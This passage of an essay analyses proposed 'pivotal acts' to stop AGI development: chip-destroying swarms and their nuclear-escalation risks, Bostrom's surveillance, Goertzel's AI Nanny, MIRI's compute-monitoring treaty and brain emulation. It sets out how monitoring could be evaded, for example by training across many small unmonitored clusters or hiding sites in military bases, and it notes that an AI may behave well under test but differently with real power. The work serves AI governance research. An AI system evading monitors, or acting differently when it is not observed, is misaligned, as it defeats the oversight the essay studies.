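Lawyers disagree about when a country may use force against a private group, such as an AI team, on another country's territory. The United States has claimed that right where the other government is unwilling or unable to stop the group. A state isn't normally responsible for what private people do unless it directs or controls them, but it can become responsible by adopting their conduct as its own. This would be a problem for the government that Wei Dai expected to seize the AI. Switching the machines off would end the ban, but if the government kept them running, other countries could hold it responsible for the continuing destruction.

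Enforcement also strengthens the target country's legal case for retaliation. Self-defence is supposed to stop an attack, not punish one that is over, so a country that lost its chips in a single day would have a weaker case for striking back a month later. But if machines kept destroying every new chip, the attack would be continuing, and the country could claim self-defence for as long as the ban lasted.

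### Warning systems and nuclear weapons

In June 1980 a faulty computer chip made American displays show incoming Soviet missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. Officers then checked the radars and satellites. They could recognise the false alarm because these were still working and showed no missiles.

If a swarm melted the processors in radars, satellite ground stations and command centres, officers would be unable to make that check. They would also have good reason to fear a nuclear attack, since an enemy planning one would want to blind them first. An attack limited to AI chips might spare these systems, because much of the equipment is old or specially built. But early reports would be confused, and a government that had just lost its data centres and weapons-simulation computers might retaliate before learning that the attack was limited.

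The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States might consider using nuclear weapons after a serious non-nuclear attack on its command or warning systems. Russia's published doctrine gives a similar warning about attacks on sites whose loss would prevent its nuclear forces from responding. Neither country is committed to launch, but a swarm that mistakenly destroyed chips in these systems could provoke a nuclear response, which would be far worse than the economic losses.

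It would also be hard to tell who launched the attack, because machines too small to see carry no national markings. The United States would lose the most and might suspect China, while China might reasonably suspect an American company or the American government. Both countries would have to decide what to do before they had good evidence.

Successfully melting chips could also frighten nuclear powers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI might locate all of a country's mobile missile launchers and so undermine its ability to strike back after a nuclear attack. Machines that can search the whole Earth for hidden chips and melt them could presumably also search for launchers, and they could melt the electronics in missiles. A nuclear power would have only the team's word that the machines wouldn't be used this way. If it expected to lose its weapons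 soon, it would have a strong reason to use them, or threaten to, while it still could. The protection an AGI could offer Singapore is therefore much less reassuring.

### Sabotage before the act

Rival governments might try to stop a pivotal act before it happens. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will disable any rival AI project that seems likely to give one country lasting dominance or to escape its makers' control. They describe an escalation from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and then strikes on data centres, and expect the threat to discourage states from pursuing such projects. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

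A team preparing to shut down every other AGI project would fit the description almost exactly. Critch had already warned that such intentions would frighten rival laboratories, and governments have far more ways to respond than laboratories do. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The example shows that leaders consider preventive attacks but may decide against them.

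If the threat works, nobody reaches the AGI that a pivotal act requires, and part of the reason for the act disappears. But the threat may not work for long. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that for a standoff to be stable, each side would have to see enough of the other's work and be able to sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better surveillance technology might make covert sabotage impractical. If AI projects also became very hard to hack, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable.

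A team that announced its plan for a pivotal act would invite sabotage, so it would have a strong reason to keep it secret. Rival governments that suspected a hidden project would have to guess how close it was to finishing, and they would be tempted to strike early in case they had only one chance.

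## Could AI-run monitoring detect and stop AGI projects worldwide?

Governments would have less reason to strike early on a guess if they could see one another's AI projects clearly. Global monitoring would give somebody that view, along with the power to shut down whatever it reveals. Its operators would act against a project only after finding it. The proposals differ mainly in scope, ranging from monitoring everything that every person does to monitoring only AI chips, large training runs and the few people able to advance the leading models.

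### Watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks how civilisation could survive an invention that let almost anyone destroy a city. He imagines a world in which everybody wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a device that hangs around the neck and continuously uploads video and sound. AI software classifies the wearer's activities and nearby objects, and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer through the device or send the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them.

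Bostrom writes that the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world output if the cost falls to about $140 per person per year. For the 2019 population of about 7.7 billion, the total would have been about $1.08 trillion. That was roughly 0.8 per cent of world output after adjusting for lower prices in poor countries, but 1.2 per cent at market exchange rates. Bostrom offers the $140 as a condition, not a forecast, and doesn't break it down. It comes to 38 cents per person per day, which would have to pay for the device, data transmission, storage, AI analysis and the officers.

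Whether that is enough depends heavily on the AI's accuracy. Suppose an officer needs five minutes to deal with each false alarm. If the software wrongly flags each person once a month, about 2.7 million officers on eight-hour shifts could keep up, but the system needs 80 million if it does so once a day.

The tags would record everything programmers type, so the authorities would not have to break any encryption. But people wear the tags, and AI systems now write a good deal of software. Bostrom designed the system for dangers that come from individuals. He puts a race to superintelligence in another category, in which powerful actors have reasons to do dangerous things, and he is unsure that domestic surveillance would help there. A government trying to win the race would be very unlikely to use its tags to arrest its own researchers. Universal surveillance would become much more relevant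 if a few private individuals could build an AGI alone.

### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposes having an AI both monitor projects and stop them. His AI Nanny would be smarter than humans by about as much as humans are smarter than apes, and it would be connected to surveillance systems worldwide and control a huge number of robots. Its purpose would be to delay the Singularity until people had worked out how to make it go well. The Singularity is the point at which technology, above all AI, transforms the world in ways no one can predict.

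Goertzel would program the Nanny to prevent any technology that threatened its ability to do its job, and to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number he calls somewhat arbitrary. It would also help abolish disease and scarcity. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. He doesn't rank these goals in his list. If a large majority wanted a new AI that the Nanny considered dangerous, the instruction to prevent threatening technology would conflict with the instruction not to do what most people oppose.

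According to the wiki article *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that making a Nanny safe would require solving most of the problems of making any superintelligence safe. Goertzel finds this sort of objection implausible. He thinks the really hard problem is making an AI keep its goals while it repeatedly redesigns itself, and the Nanny is forbidden to redesign itself in this way. That removes one problem, but the Nanny's job would still cover almost everything people do. Goertzel concedes that nobody has a perfect way to specify its goals, and that it might misinterpret even an instruction to listen when people say it has misinterpreted them.

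He also accepts that the plan would need something like a world government. Either the great powers would have to cooperate much more than they do, or one party would install the Nanny without asking anyone else, which would be a pivotal act. A later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, considers a Nanny that prevents the Singularity for ever as well.

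### A treaty that watches chips

MIRI's draft treaty is far narrower. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, each with its own means of checking the other. The rules depend on how much calculation a training run uses:

- above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, training is illegal;
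- between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the run;
- below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.

The upper limit is strict enough that developers could not train DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP) again, though people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and because they expect better methods to make a 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP model considerably more capable by the time an agreement takes effect.

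Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, they perform about 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP a year, so their owner would need about four years to reach the upper limit but only about two weeks to pass the lower one. The limit on chips therefore makes it hard to carry out a forbidden run in one unmonitored place, but it does little to reveal a medium-sized run that the owner should have declared.

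The agreement would also restrict research that improves general AI or makes violations harder to detect. During the medium-sized runs, inspectors would check that developers used only approved training methods, because an unfamiliar method would suggest forbidden research. If a state or company broke the rules, the coalition could start with diplomacy and sanctions, then escalate to disrupting the project.

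### What gives a project away

Large data centres are easy to find. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the treaty, Scher (2025) said that one H100 draws about as much power as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them draws as much as a town. Companies also tend to announce where they are building. An owner could keep a site's power demand off the public grid by installing private generators, but nearly all the electricity becomes heat, and satellites with infrared cameras can detect heat from large cooling systems.

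Sixteen AI chips would be harder to detect, because they use less power than a supermarket. AI could compare the electricity use, heat and declared business of millions of buildings and flag the unusual ones. It would need electricity companies' records, and someone would still have to go inside each flagged building to learn whether it contained AI chips, a bakery or a cannabis farm.

Chips are easiest to track when they leave the factory. Scher guesses that about three factories make all the processor dies for AI chips. If so, inspectors could count everything that leaves them. Chips become harder to track as they pass through distributors and shell companies. AI can help by reading invoices, customs declarations and company registers in dozens of languages and looking for contradictions, such as the gap Juniewicz found between Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. However, finding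 a contradiction doesn't reveal where the chips are.

Network traffic may reveal machines that are training a model together, because they exchange large amounts of data at regular intervals. Encryption hides the contents of the data but not its amount or timing, and AI is good at recognising such patterns. Whoever runs the monitoring would first need traffic records from network operators, many in countries that might refuse access.

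Researchers' behavior can also reveal a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly concluded that they were working on a bomb. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Software could track their publications, employers and travel, and flag when twenty of them left their jobs and moved to the same city. Inspectors would then have to interview them, and a government hiding a project could block the interviews or tell the researchers what to say.

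AI probably helps least with reports from insiders. It can translate a report and check it against other evidence, but an engineer will speak up only if somebody can protect their family afterwards. AI also makes it easy to produce hundreds of convincing false reports, for example about a rival's lawful laboratory.

The draft agreement relies partly on challenge inspections to settle suspicions. In these, one country asks for inspectors to visit a suspicious site in another. Better analysis would strengthen the case for an inspection, but the inspectors would still need permission to enter.

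### What the chips are doing

Inspectors who find a group of chips still need to know whether the chips are training a new model or only running an existing one. Scher describes several ways to check, all at an early stage of research.

Ideally, chips would record their own activity and report it in detail. But a hostile state might own the chips and have plenty of time to tamper with them unobserved, and current chips are not secure enough to withstand that. Owners could also refuse to install the reporting software. Scher and colleagues therefore expect inspectors to need regular physical access at first, while engineers develop chips that resist tampering. Such chips would allow more lawful uses with fewer inspections.

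Inspectors could also limit communication between chips. When many chips train one model, groups of them work on different data and then combine their results, which requires sending a great deal of data between groups. Chips that answer users' questions can work almost independently. If inspectors slowed the connections between groups of, for example, 64 chips, the chips could still serve users but would be very inefficient at training a large model together.

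An owner could also give inspectors a record of every calculation, and the inspectors could repeat a random sample on their own machines. If the owner has falsified a fraction *f* of the record, the chance that *k* samples include at least one false entry is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With 1 per cent falsified, 300 samples give a 95 per cent chance of catching it. If the record contains a million entries, this means repeating only a small part of the work. But sampling cannot reveal work that the owner left out of the record, so inspectors would also need a way to show that the chips had no idle time, perhaps by measuring their power use.

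AI would help most with reading the records. Training is becoming harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because developers now train models partly by having them generate huge numbers of answers and rewarding the good ones. On the chip, most of that work looks like answering users. An AI that could read the code might tell the two apart, provided the owner showed it the real code.

### One hundred false alarms

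Suppose the monitors scan 10,000 sites, five of which contain an illicit AGI project. The system flags 99 per cent of illicit projects and wrongly flags 1 per cent of lawful sites. On average, the results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit sites | 4.95 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Lawful sites | 99.95 | 9,895.05 | 9,995 |
| All sites | 104.9 | 9,895.1 | 10,000 |

The system finds nearly every illicit project, but only 4.95 of the 104.9 alarms, or 4.7 per cent, are correct. False alarms outnumber true ones because there are about 2,000 times as many lawful sites as illicit ones. The system also has about a 5 per cent chance of missing at least one of the five illicit projects.

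This is an excellent result if each alarm leads to an inspection. Inspectors would have to visit about 105 sites instead of 10,000, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already carries out over 2,000 nuclear inspections a year. But if the response is to destroy the equipment, the enforcers would wreck about 100 hospitals, banks, universities and other lawful sites to stop five projects. Some of those sites would probably belong to countries with nuclear weapons.

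Bostrom expects that, after terrorists had destroyed a few cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter. The ratio in the example here is lower, at 20 lawful sites for each illicit one. But bombing a data centre kills people and may start a war, whereas a court can release a prisoner. An AGI ban also might not follow a disaster that everyone had seen, and Bostrom thinks the will to act may never appear without such clear evidence.

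A further check helps a great deal if it uses different evidence. If inspectors who visit the flagged sites are as accurate as the original system and make unrelated mistakes, they confirm about 4.9 illicit projects and wrongly accuse one lawful site, so 83 per cent of their accusations are correct. Having another AI check the same satellite images would help much less, because it would probably make many of the same mistakes.

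If an AI acted on the first alarm, it could wrongly flag no more than about five lawful sites in a million if it were to be wrong only once in a hundred times. Nobody could measure such a low error rate beforehand, especially when people hiding a project are trying to disguise it as a lawful site. Setting the system to flag fewer sites would reduce false alarms but let more illicit projects through, and a single one might be enough to end the world.

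### Smaller and more scattered projects

The limit of 16 chips would not stay safe for long if research continued. Even at the 3-fold yearly rate given earlier, the limit would have to fall to about five chips after a year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and say doing so would be morally undesirable anyway. They therefore want to restrict research as well as hardware.

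Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the compute required about 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another such invention could make the existing limit unsafe before inspectors learned of it. The ban on research would have to prevent this, and they call the means of verifying that ban one of the plan's weak points.

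Developers may also be able to train one model on many small clusters. By 2025 small companies had trained language models with around ten billion parameters on machines spread over several continents and connected by the ordinary internet. These runs were far smaller than the largest data-centre runs, but researchers have kept reducing the amount of data the machines need to exchange. Usually, each cluster trains by itself for hundreds of steps before the clusters combine their changes to the model.

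A model with 50 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is 100 gigabytes. Sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 13 minutes. If each training step takes ten seconds and the clusters share their results after every step, training is roughly 80 times slower than it would be with instant communication. If they share results only every 500 steps, it is about 16 per cent slower.

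Fifty clusters of 16 chips, each small enough to avoid monitoring, would cost about $25 million. At half speed, they could perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about five weeks, including communication delays. Producing an equally good model would probably take somewhat longer, because training tends to progress less with each step when clusters share updates less often. But limits on communication that easily prevent ordinary training could fail to stop this method. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought enough chips into China to equip about 41,000 clusters of this size.

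Scattering a project also creates new ways to discover it. Each cluster in the example would upload about 1.5 terabytes a day, which a network operator could easily notice, though plenty of lawful businesses send as much. Maintaining equipment at fifty addresses would also involve more people who might reveal the project. Scattered projects are harder to find than a large data centre, but probably not impossible to find as long as dangerous models still take hundreds of chips to train.

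### States that refuse inspection

A treaty cannot directly bind a country that doesn't sign it. Under MIRI's draft, members would stop selling AI chips and chipmaking equipment to such countries, and could impose sanctions. Scher and colleagues expect nearly every state to follow if the United States and China lead, and they may be right about small states that import all their chips. It would be harder if the United States or China refused, because the other would then have to give up its own AI development or watch from outside for secret projects in the country that refused.

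Even countries that sign an agreement may cheat. Because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding some chips, Scher and colleagues reject a system in which countries volunteer their chips for monitoring. They think large secret government AI facilities probably don't exist yet but may appear as governments grasp what superintelligence could do for them. A government could put one inside a military base, where it already has reasons to keep foreigners out.

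An AI that monitored the world without permission could use satellite images and any traffic it could intercept. To see inside a base, it would have to break into the base's computers or smuggle in sensors. Other governments would treat this as espionage, and perhaps as preparation for an attack. The AI's owners could not send inspectors to check an alarm, so they would have to either do nothing or use force based on much weaker evidence than an inspection would provide.

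Bostrom argues that if a single malicious person could start a pandemic that kills billions, a country that declined to monitor its citizens closely enough would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates, even if it declined because its constitution protects privacy. An effective global authority could compel that country to comply. But creating such an authority is itself difficult, and an AI cannot supply the right to compel states if governments have not granted it. How an AI might help governments reach agreement is a separate question.

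### Regulation instead of a pivotal act

In *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* (2023), Otto Barten argues that people who want to prevent extinction should focus on regulation. He agrees with Yudkowsky that one safe AI is not enough, but notes that the leading laboratories do not seem to be planning a pivotal act. Even if they solve alignment, they will therefore need regulation to keep everyone else from building dangerous AI. Barten reasons that if governments can deny advanced AI to almost everyone, they can also deny it to the laboratories, so preventing extinction does not require solving alignment.

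This argument is fairly convincing technically, because inspectors could watch one more laboratory using much the same methods. But the last few laboratories are by far the hardest to stop politically, because they have the most money and the support of the most powerful governments. Barten admits that regulation is difficult, but thinks it is more likely to work than solving alignment in time and then carrying out a successful pivotal act. He also mentions a compromise in which governments regulate AI hardware with the help of aligned AIs. This would resemble a pivotal act but would probably be legal.

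One commenter replied that a system strong enough to prevent unauthorised AI permanently would have to be more stable than any state in history, and that people might never be able to get rid of it if it became oppressive. The commenter could not think of an institution that could stop every forbidden AI and yet be unable to silence dissidents or enrich its own officials. Barten answered that people would keep their democracies and freedom of speech, and that only some companies and researchers would lose some freedoms, as already happens under other regulations.

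They may have been imagining different systems. Inspecting a few hundred data centres gives a government little power over ordinary citizens, but searching every home computer for illegal software gives it a great deal. Falling compute requirements would push any lasting ban towards searching home computers, unless governments could also stop the research that lowers those requirements.

### Safeguards against abuse

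Bostrom acknowledges much of the danger. He writes that his tags could help despots prevent rebellion and let an intolerant majority punish unpopular beliefs, and that a bad world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* criticises his case for surveillance, but when a reader pointed out that he acknowledges these dangers, its author admitted to some sloppy wording about his position. Bostrom argues only that dangerous inventions are one good reason for surveillance, not that this reason outweighs the reasons against it.

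His safeguards are mostly technical. Software would blur intimate body parts and hide faces and names until investigators needed them. Both AI and human supervisors would watch the officers. Several independent groups would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each decision-maker would see only the information needed for the decision. In one version, the software sends an anonymous recording to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities see it only if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation. Governments might also build the whole system in advance and leave most of it switched off.

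That last safeguard could fail over time. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez's warning that cameras in every home might operate lawfully for years and then come under the control of people who would use them against the public. The other safeguards have a similar weakness, because a government that controls both the software and the police can remove the blurring or choose the citizens who vote.

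Scher and colleagues suggest putting several countries in control, defining the inspectors' powers narrowly, and making the system transparent. They also argue that the present course is more likely to end in tyranny than the treaty is. If a private company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. This argument is good for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but much weaker for those who expect AI to improve slowly or power over it to remain widely spread. Scher and colleagues also compare the treaty only with an unregulated race, although milder regulations might carry less risk of tyranny than either.

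### What states could do without an AGI

Governments could begin much of this now. They could count the chips leaving factories, require owners to register large groups of chips, and send inspectors to the biggest data centres, most of which are easy to find. They could also interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues believe their full agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but that the political will is missing. They suggest starting with openness and confidence-building measures, then adding restrictions in stages.

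Barnett argues for acting before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards inspectors would also have to control who runs it. For the same reason, a developer that waits until it has built an AGI to monitor its rivals would have a harder job than governments have today.

AI would still be useful for monitoring. Existing systems can search satellite images, trade records and network traffic for suspicious patterns, so that work does not require an AGI. A more capable AI might inspect a company's code, report only whether it broke the rules, and then be erased, so that rivals could check one another without learning trade secrets. The rivals would first have to agree on an AI that they all trusted to report truthfully and keep the code secret. AI might also help engineers design chips that the chips' owners could not tamper with.

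Only two tasks seem to require an AI as powerful as the one in a pivotal act. One is finding projects small enough to fit in a private house, for which the AI would have to look into everyone's home. The other is stopping governments that refuse to cooperate, for which it would have to overpower an army. Somebody would also have to decide which alarms justified force. One proposal, to have emulated humans watch the AGI projects, would at least leave that decision to people.

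## Could fast brain emulation do the job without destroying anything?

Two plans rely on fast brain emulation. One, apparently proposed by Rob Bensinger, would have thousands of emulated thinkers watch the world's AGI projects. He wanted an act that would be easier to align than melting GPUs, and he cared more about that than about sparing property.

In Arbital's version, about fifty uploaded researchers work on alignment at 10,000 times human speed, and there are no watchers. Yudkowsky writes in an Arbital passage quoted in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* that uploads could do "decades or centuries of unrushed serial research" where ordinary researchers would have to hurry. He thinks this alone could plausibly decide whether the future achieves nearly all of its possible value or almost none.

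The researchers need speed above all, because each idea builds on earlier ones and adding people can't speed up the work much. Many people can share the work of watching, so having enough watchers matters more than how fast they are. This difference considerably affects how many computers are needed.

### Preserving and scanning a brain

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap that was the first systematic estimate of what emulation would take. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reviews the progress since then and keeps the roadmap's distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as a brain by any method, while an emulation produces them by running the same internal processes at some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If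 asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably invent one, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or say that it doesn't. A pivotal act needs an emulation because the reason for trusting the copies is that they think the way trusted people do.

Technicians scan a brain by preserving its structure with chemicals, removing it from the skull, slicing it and imaging the slices. No existing method can map all the synapses (the junctions between neurons) in a living brain. The plan destroys no property, but it requires killing the volunteers, who remain dead at least until their emulations run.

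Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that about twenty of the best electron microscopes, running continuously, would need roughly four years to image one mouse brain. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so the same twenty would take nearly 10,000 years. Expansion microscopy, a newer method, swells the tissue in a gel until an ordinary light microscope can make out the synapses. It can also identify the proteins in a synapse, which electron microscopes mostly cannot do.

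*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a forum memo from 2026, estimates that 16,000 expansion-type microscopes could image a human brain in a year and would cost about $4 billion. Manufacturers now make a few hundred comparable instruments a year. The estimate combines the sharpness of one existing system with the speed of another, but nobody has built a machine that has both. The AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices behind the figures, so the figures are best treated as rough guesses.

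Scanning fifty brains within a year would take 800,000 such microscopes. A team in a hurry would probably scan a few people and copy them, so its fifty researchers would have much the same blind spots.

Arbital assumes that the AI designs its own scanners. The memo doubts that even a superintelligence could find a fundamentally better method, though it concedes that it hasn't considered the alternatives, including nanobots, in depth. Any scanner has to extract several petabytes of information from details about 15 nanometres across, spread through more than a litre of tissue. Scanners made of molecular machines would first require a technology that nobody has.

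### From images to a wiring diagram

Software traces each neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a complete map of the neurons and their connections. John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues published the first in 1986, after tracing the roughly 300 neurons of a roundworm by hand. In 2024, researchers completed the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's.

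| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped so far | Most advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | Whole nervous system | A worm that crawls in a simulated world but can't learn |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | Whole brain | Predicts some of the activity behind feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2 per cent of the brain | Pieces of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | Highly simplified neurons, far slower than real time |

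The mouse data come from MICrONS, a consortium that published its results in 2025. It first recorded about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of a living mouse, then imaged a cubic millimetre of the same tissue, which contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software found the synapses automatically, but by January 2025 people had checked only about 1,700 of the axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output.

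Proofreading has been the most expensive step. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading it another $7–21 billion. The proofreading works out to $100–300 per neuron, and even at the lower price, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion to proofread.

An AGI would probably help most with this step, because tracing is a problem of reading images and there is no obvious reason why a capable AI would need people to do it. The latest tracing software already makes about a tenth as many of the most important errors as earlier software. Zanichelli and colleagues think this brings the cost of proofreading a cubic millimetre down to roughly the cost of imaging it. Another team labels neurons with random combinations of 18 proteins, so that software can recognise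 the same cell on both sides of a damaged patch.

### What the wiring leaves out

The worm's wiring has been public for forty years, but nobody has faithfully emulated a worm. The most advanced model, BAAIWorm, reproduces the worm's basic movements, but the model's synapses never change. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet run a whole-brain fly model in which every neuron is at least as active as in a resting fly.

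A wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly one neuron affects another or how a cell responds to the chemicals around it. Researchers could work this out by recording living neurons, but they have never recorded 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to catch every signal. They have recorded about half of the worm's nervous system and about 80 per cent of a young zebrafish's brain, mostly too slowly to separate one signal from the next. In mice, light scatters too much to image neurons deeper than about 1.5 millimetres. For a mammal, researchers will have to infer what most cells do from their structure and molecules, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning the rules that relate structure to activity in worms, flies and fish, where both can be measured, then applying them to larger brains.

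The memo separates what a neuron does over milliseconds from how its connections change over hours and days. Experimenters have tested equations for the fast part for decades. The slow part depends on genes, hormones, sleep and the production of new proteins, and is much less well understood. An emulation without the slow part might behave plausibly for a few minutes but could not form lasting memories, so it could not do alignment research and would do poorly at keeping watch.

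To find the slow rules, an AGI could have laboratories grow neurons, stimulate them, preserve them at set times and examine their molecules. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements would be needed. Each batch of neurons also needs one to three months to mature, regardless of how capable the AI is. Simulating the molecules would avoid the wait, but with present methods each measurement would cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much.

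Someone must then check the emulation, and the field has no agreed tests. Very different model settings can produce similar brain activity, so an emulation can pass a test without working in the right way. Researchers can compare an emulated mouse's behaviour with that of living mice. If the emulation is of a human researcher, the researcher's friends could question it and mathematicians could give it problems. But its judgement after decades of fast, isolated work matters most, and testers would have nothing to compare that with because no human has ever lived that way. An AI is similarly hard to test, because it may behave well in the laboratory but differently once it has real power.

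### Would emulation arrive in time?

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* calls human brain emulation "likely a few decades away". Schons, quoted in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, expects a convincing mouse model in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions, if researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons. He adds that the work could easily cost ten times as much, and that the human model could take 20 to 50 years longer.

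Nobody proposing a pivotal act expects to wait that long, because an AGI is supposed to do the work. The memo breaks down the time it would need:

- three to twelve months to learn how neurons behave and change;
- two to four months to emulate a mouse and check it;
- two to four months to scan a human.

These steps mostly have to happen in order, so together they take 7 to 20 months. With a three-month lead, the low end of Yudkowsky's estimate, the plan fails before anyone scans a human. With two years, the high end, the emulations would have 4 to 17 months to work. At five times human speed, about the memo's upper limit for current hardware, that gives them between 20 months and 7 years of research. At Arbital's 10,000 times human speed, even four months would give them more than 3,000 years, so most of the value of Arbital's plan comes from that speedup.

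### A billion H100s

The 2008 roadmap estimates that emulating a brain at human speed takes 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP a second if the model only needs to track when each neuron fires. Suppose the team wants 1,000 copies at 1,000 times human speed:

10<sup>18</sup> × 1,000 × 1,000 = 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP a second

A thousand watchers thinking a thousand times faster than humans would do the work of a million people who never sleep. Running them would take a billion H100s at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second each, about 32 times the world's mid-2026 stock. Arbital's fifty researchers, at 10,000 times human speed, would need half as many chips.

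The answer depends enormously on how much detail the emulation needs:

| Level of detail | FLOP a second for one copy at human speed | H100s for 1,000 copies at 1,000 times the speed | Compared with the mid-2026 stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough to match the brain's abilities (Carlsmith's 2020 estimate) | 10<sup>15</sup> | 1 million | 3 per cent |
| When each neuron fires (2008 roadmap) | 10<sup>18</sup> | 1 billion | 32 times |
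| Five electrical compartments in each neuron, with simple synapses (2025 report) | 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 14 billion | 450 times |
| Detailed electrical behaviour throughout each cell (2008 roadmap) | 10<sup>22</sup> | 10 trillion | 320,000 times |

The smallest figure is Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of how much computing it takes to do what a brain does by any method, rather than by emulation in particular. A team might get closer to that figure by training a small neural network to imitate a finished emulation, but the network would be a simulation in the roadmap's sense, and the team would have much less reason to trust it.

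The other rows probably overstate how fast the chips would run. An H100 reaches its top speed using circuits that multiply large matrices, and brain simulation can't use those circuits. According to the memo, an H100 doing this kind of work performs only 67 trillion operations a second, about a fifteenth of its top speed. At that rate, the estimate of a billion H100s rises to 15 billion.

Most neurons are silent most of the time, so a program could save computation by updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it. With this and other savings, the memo reduces the 2025 report's requirement from 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP a second to between 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup>, even after adding the slow changes that the report leaves out. Memory then becomes the limit, because storing the state of every synapse takes 10,000 to 40,000 H100s. The memo uses 20,000 as its central figure.

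On that figure, fifty researchers would need a million H100s, about 3 per cent of the mid-2026 stock, which would cost about $17.5 billion a year at $2 per chip per hour. A large AI company could afford that. A thousand watchers would need 20 million H100s, nearly two-thirds of the stock, at about $350 billion a year. Both groups would think at one to five times human speed. So existing chips could just about support Arbital's fifty researchers or Bensinger's large numbers, but not at the speed proposed in either plan.

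Adding chips doesn't solve this. The emulation has to update every neuron once per 0.1 milliseconds of the emulated person's time. At 10,000 times human speed, each update has to finish in 10 billionths of a second, the time light takes to travel three metres. A message between chips in a data centre takes about 100 times as long. The chips could exchange messages less often, because signals between distant parts of a real brain take a few milliseconds to arrive, but this would probably gain a factor of ten or so. The largest existing simulation, which ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 GPUs in 2024, was about 120 times slower than a brain. The emulated researchers in Arbital's proposal would have to run more than a million times faster than that.

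Fast emulation therefore needs new computers, perhaps a few metres across, with memory and calculation packed closely together. They don't obviously violate any law of physics, and in Arbital's proposal the AI would build them. One forum commenter suggested a limited AI that designs a nanofactory to make ultra-fast computers for emulation. But a conventional chip factory takes years to build and a nanofactory may be impossible, so this part of the plan could take longer than all the neuroscience.

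The plan also needs the hardware that the GPU example destroys, so a team could not burn every GPU to gain time and then run emulations. It could spare its own chips, but then it would be asking the rest of the world to accept that only one group may keep any. If it left everyone's chips alone, its rivals would go on training AI while it scanned brains. Buying two-thirds of the world's GPUs would certainly slow those rivals, but the GPUs' owners would be very unlikely to sell in the middle of a race.

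### Would the copies stay sane and trustworthy?

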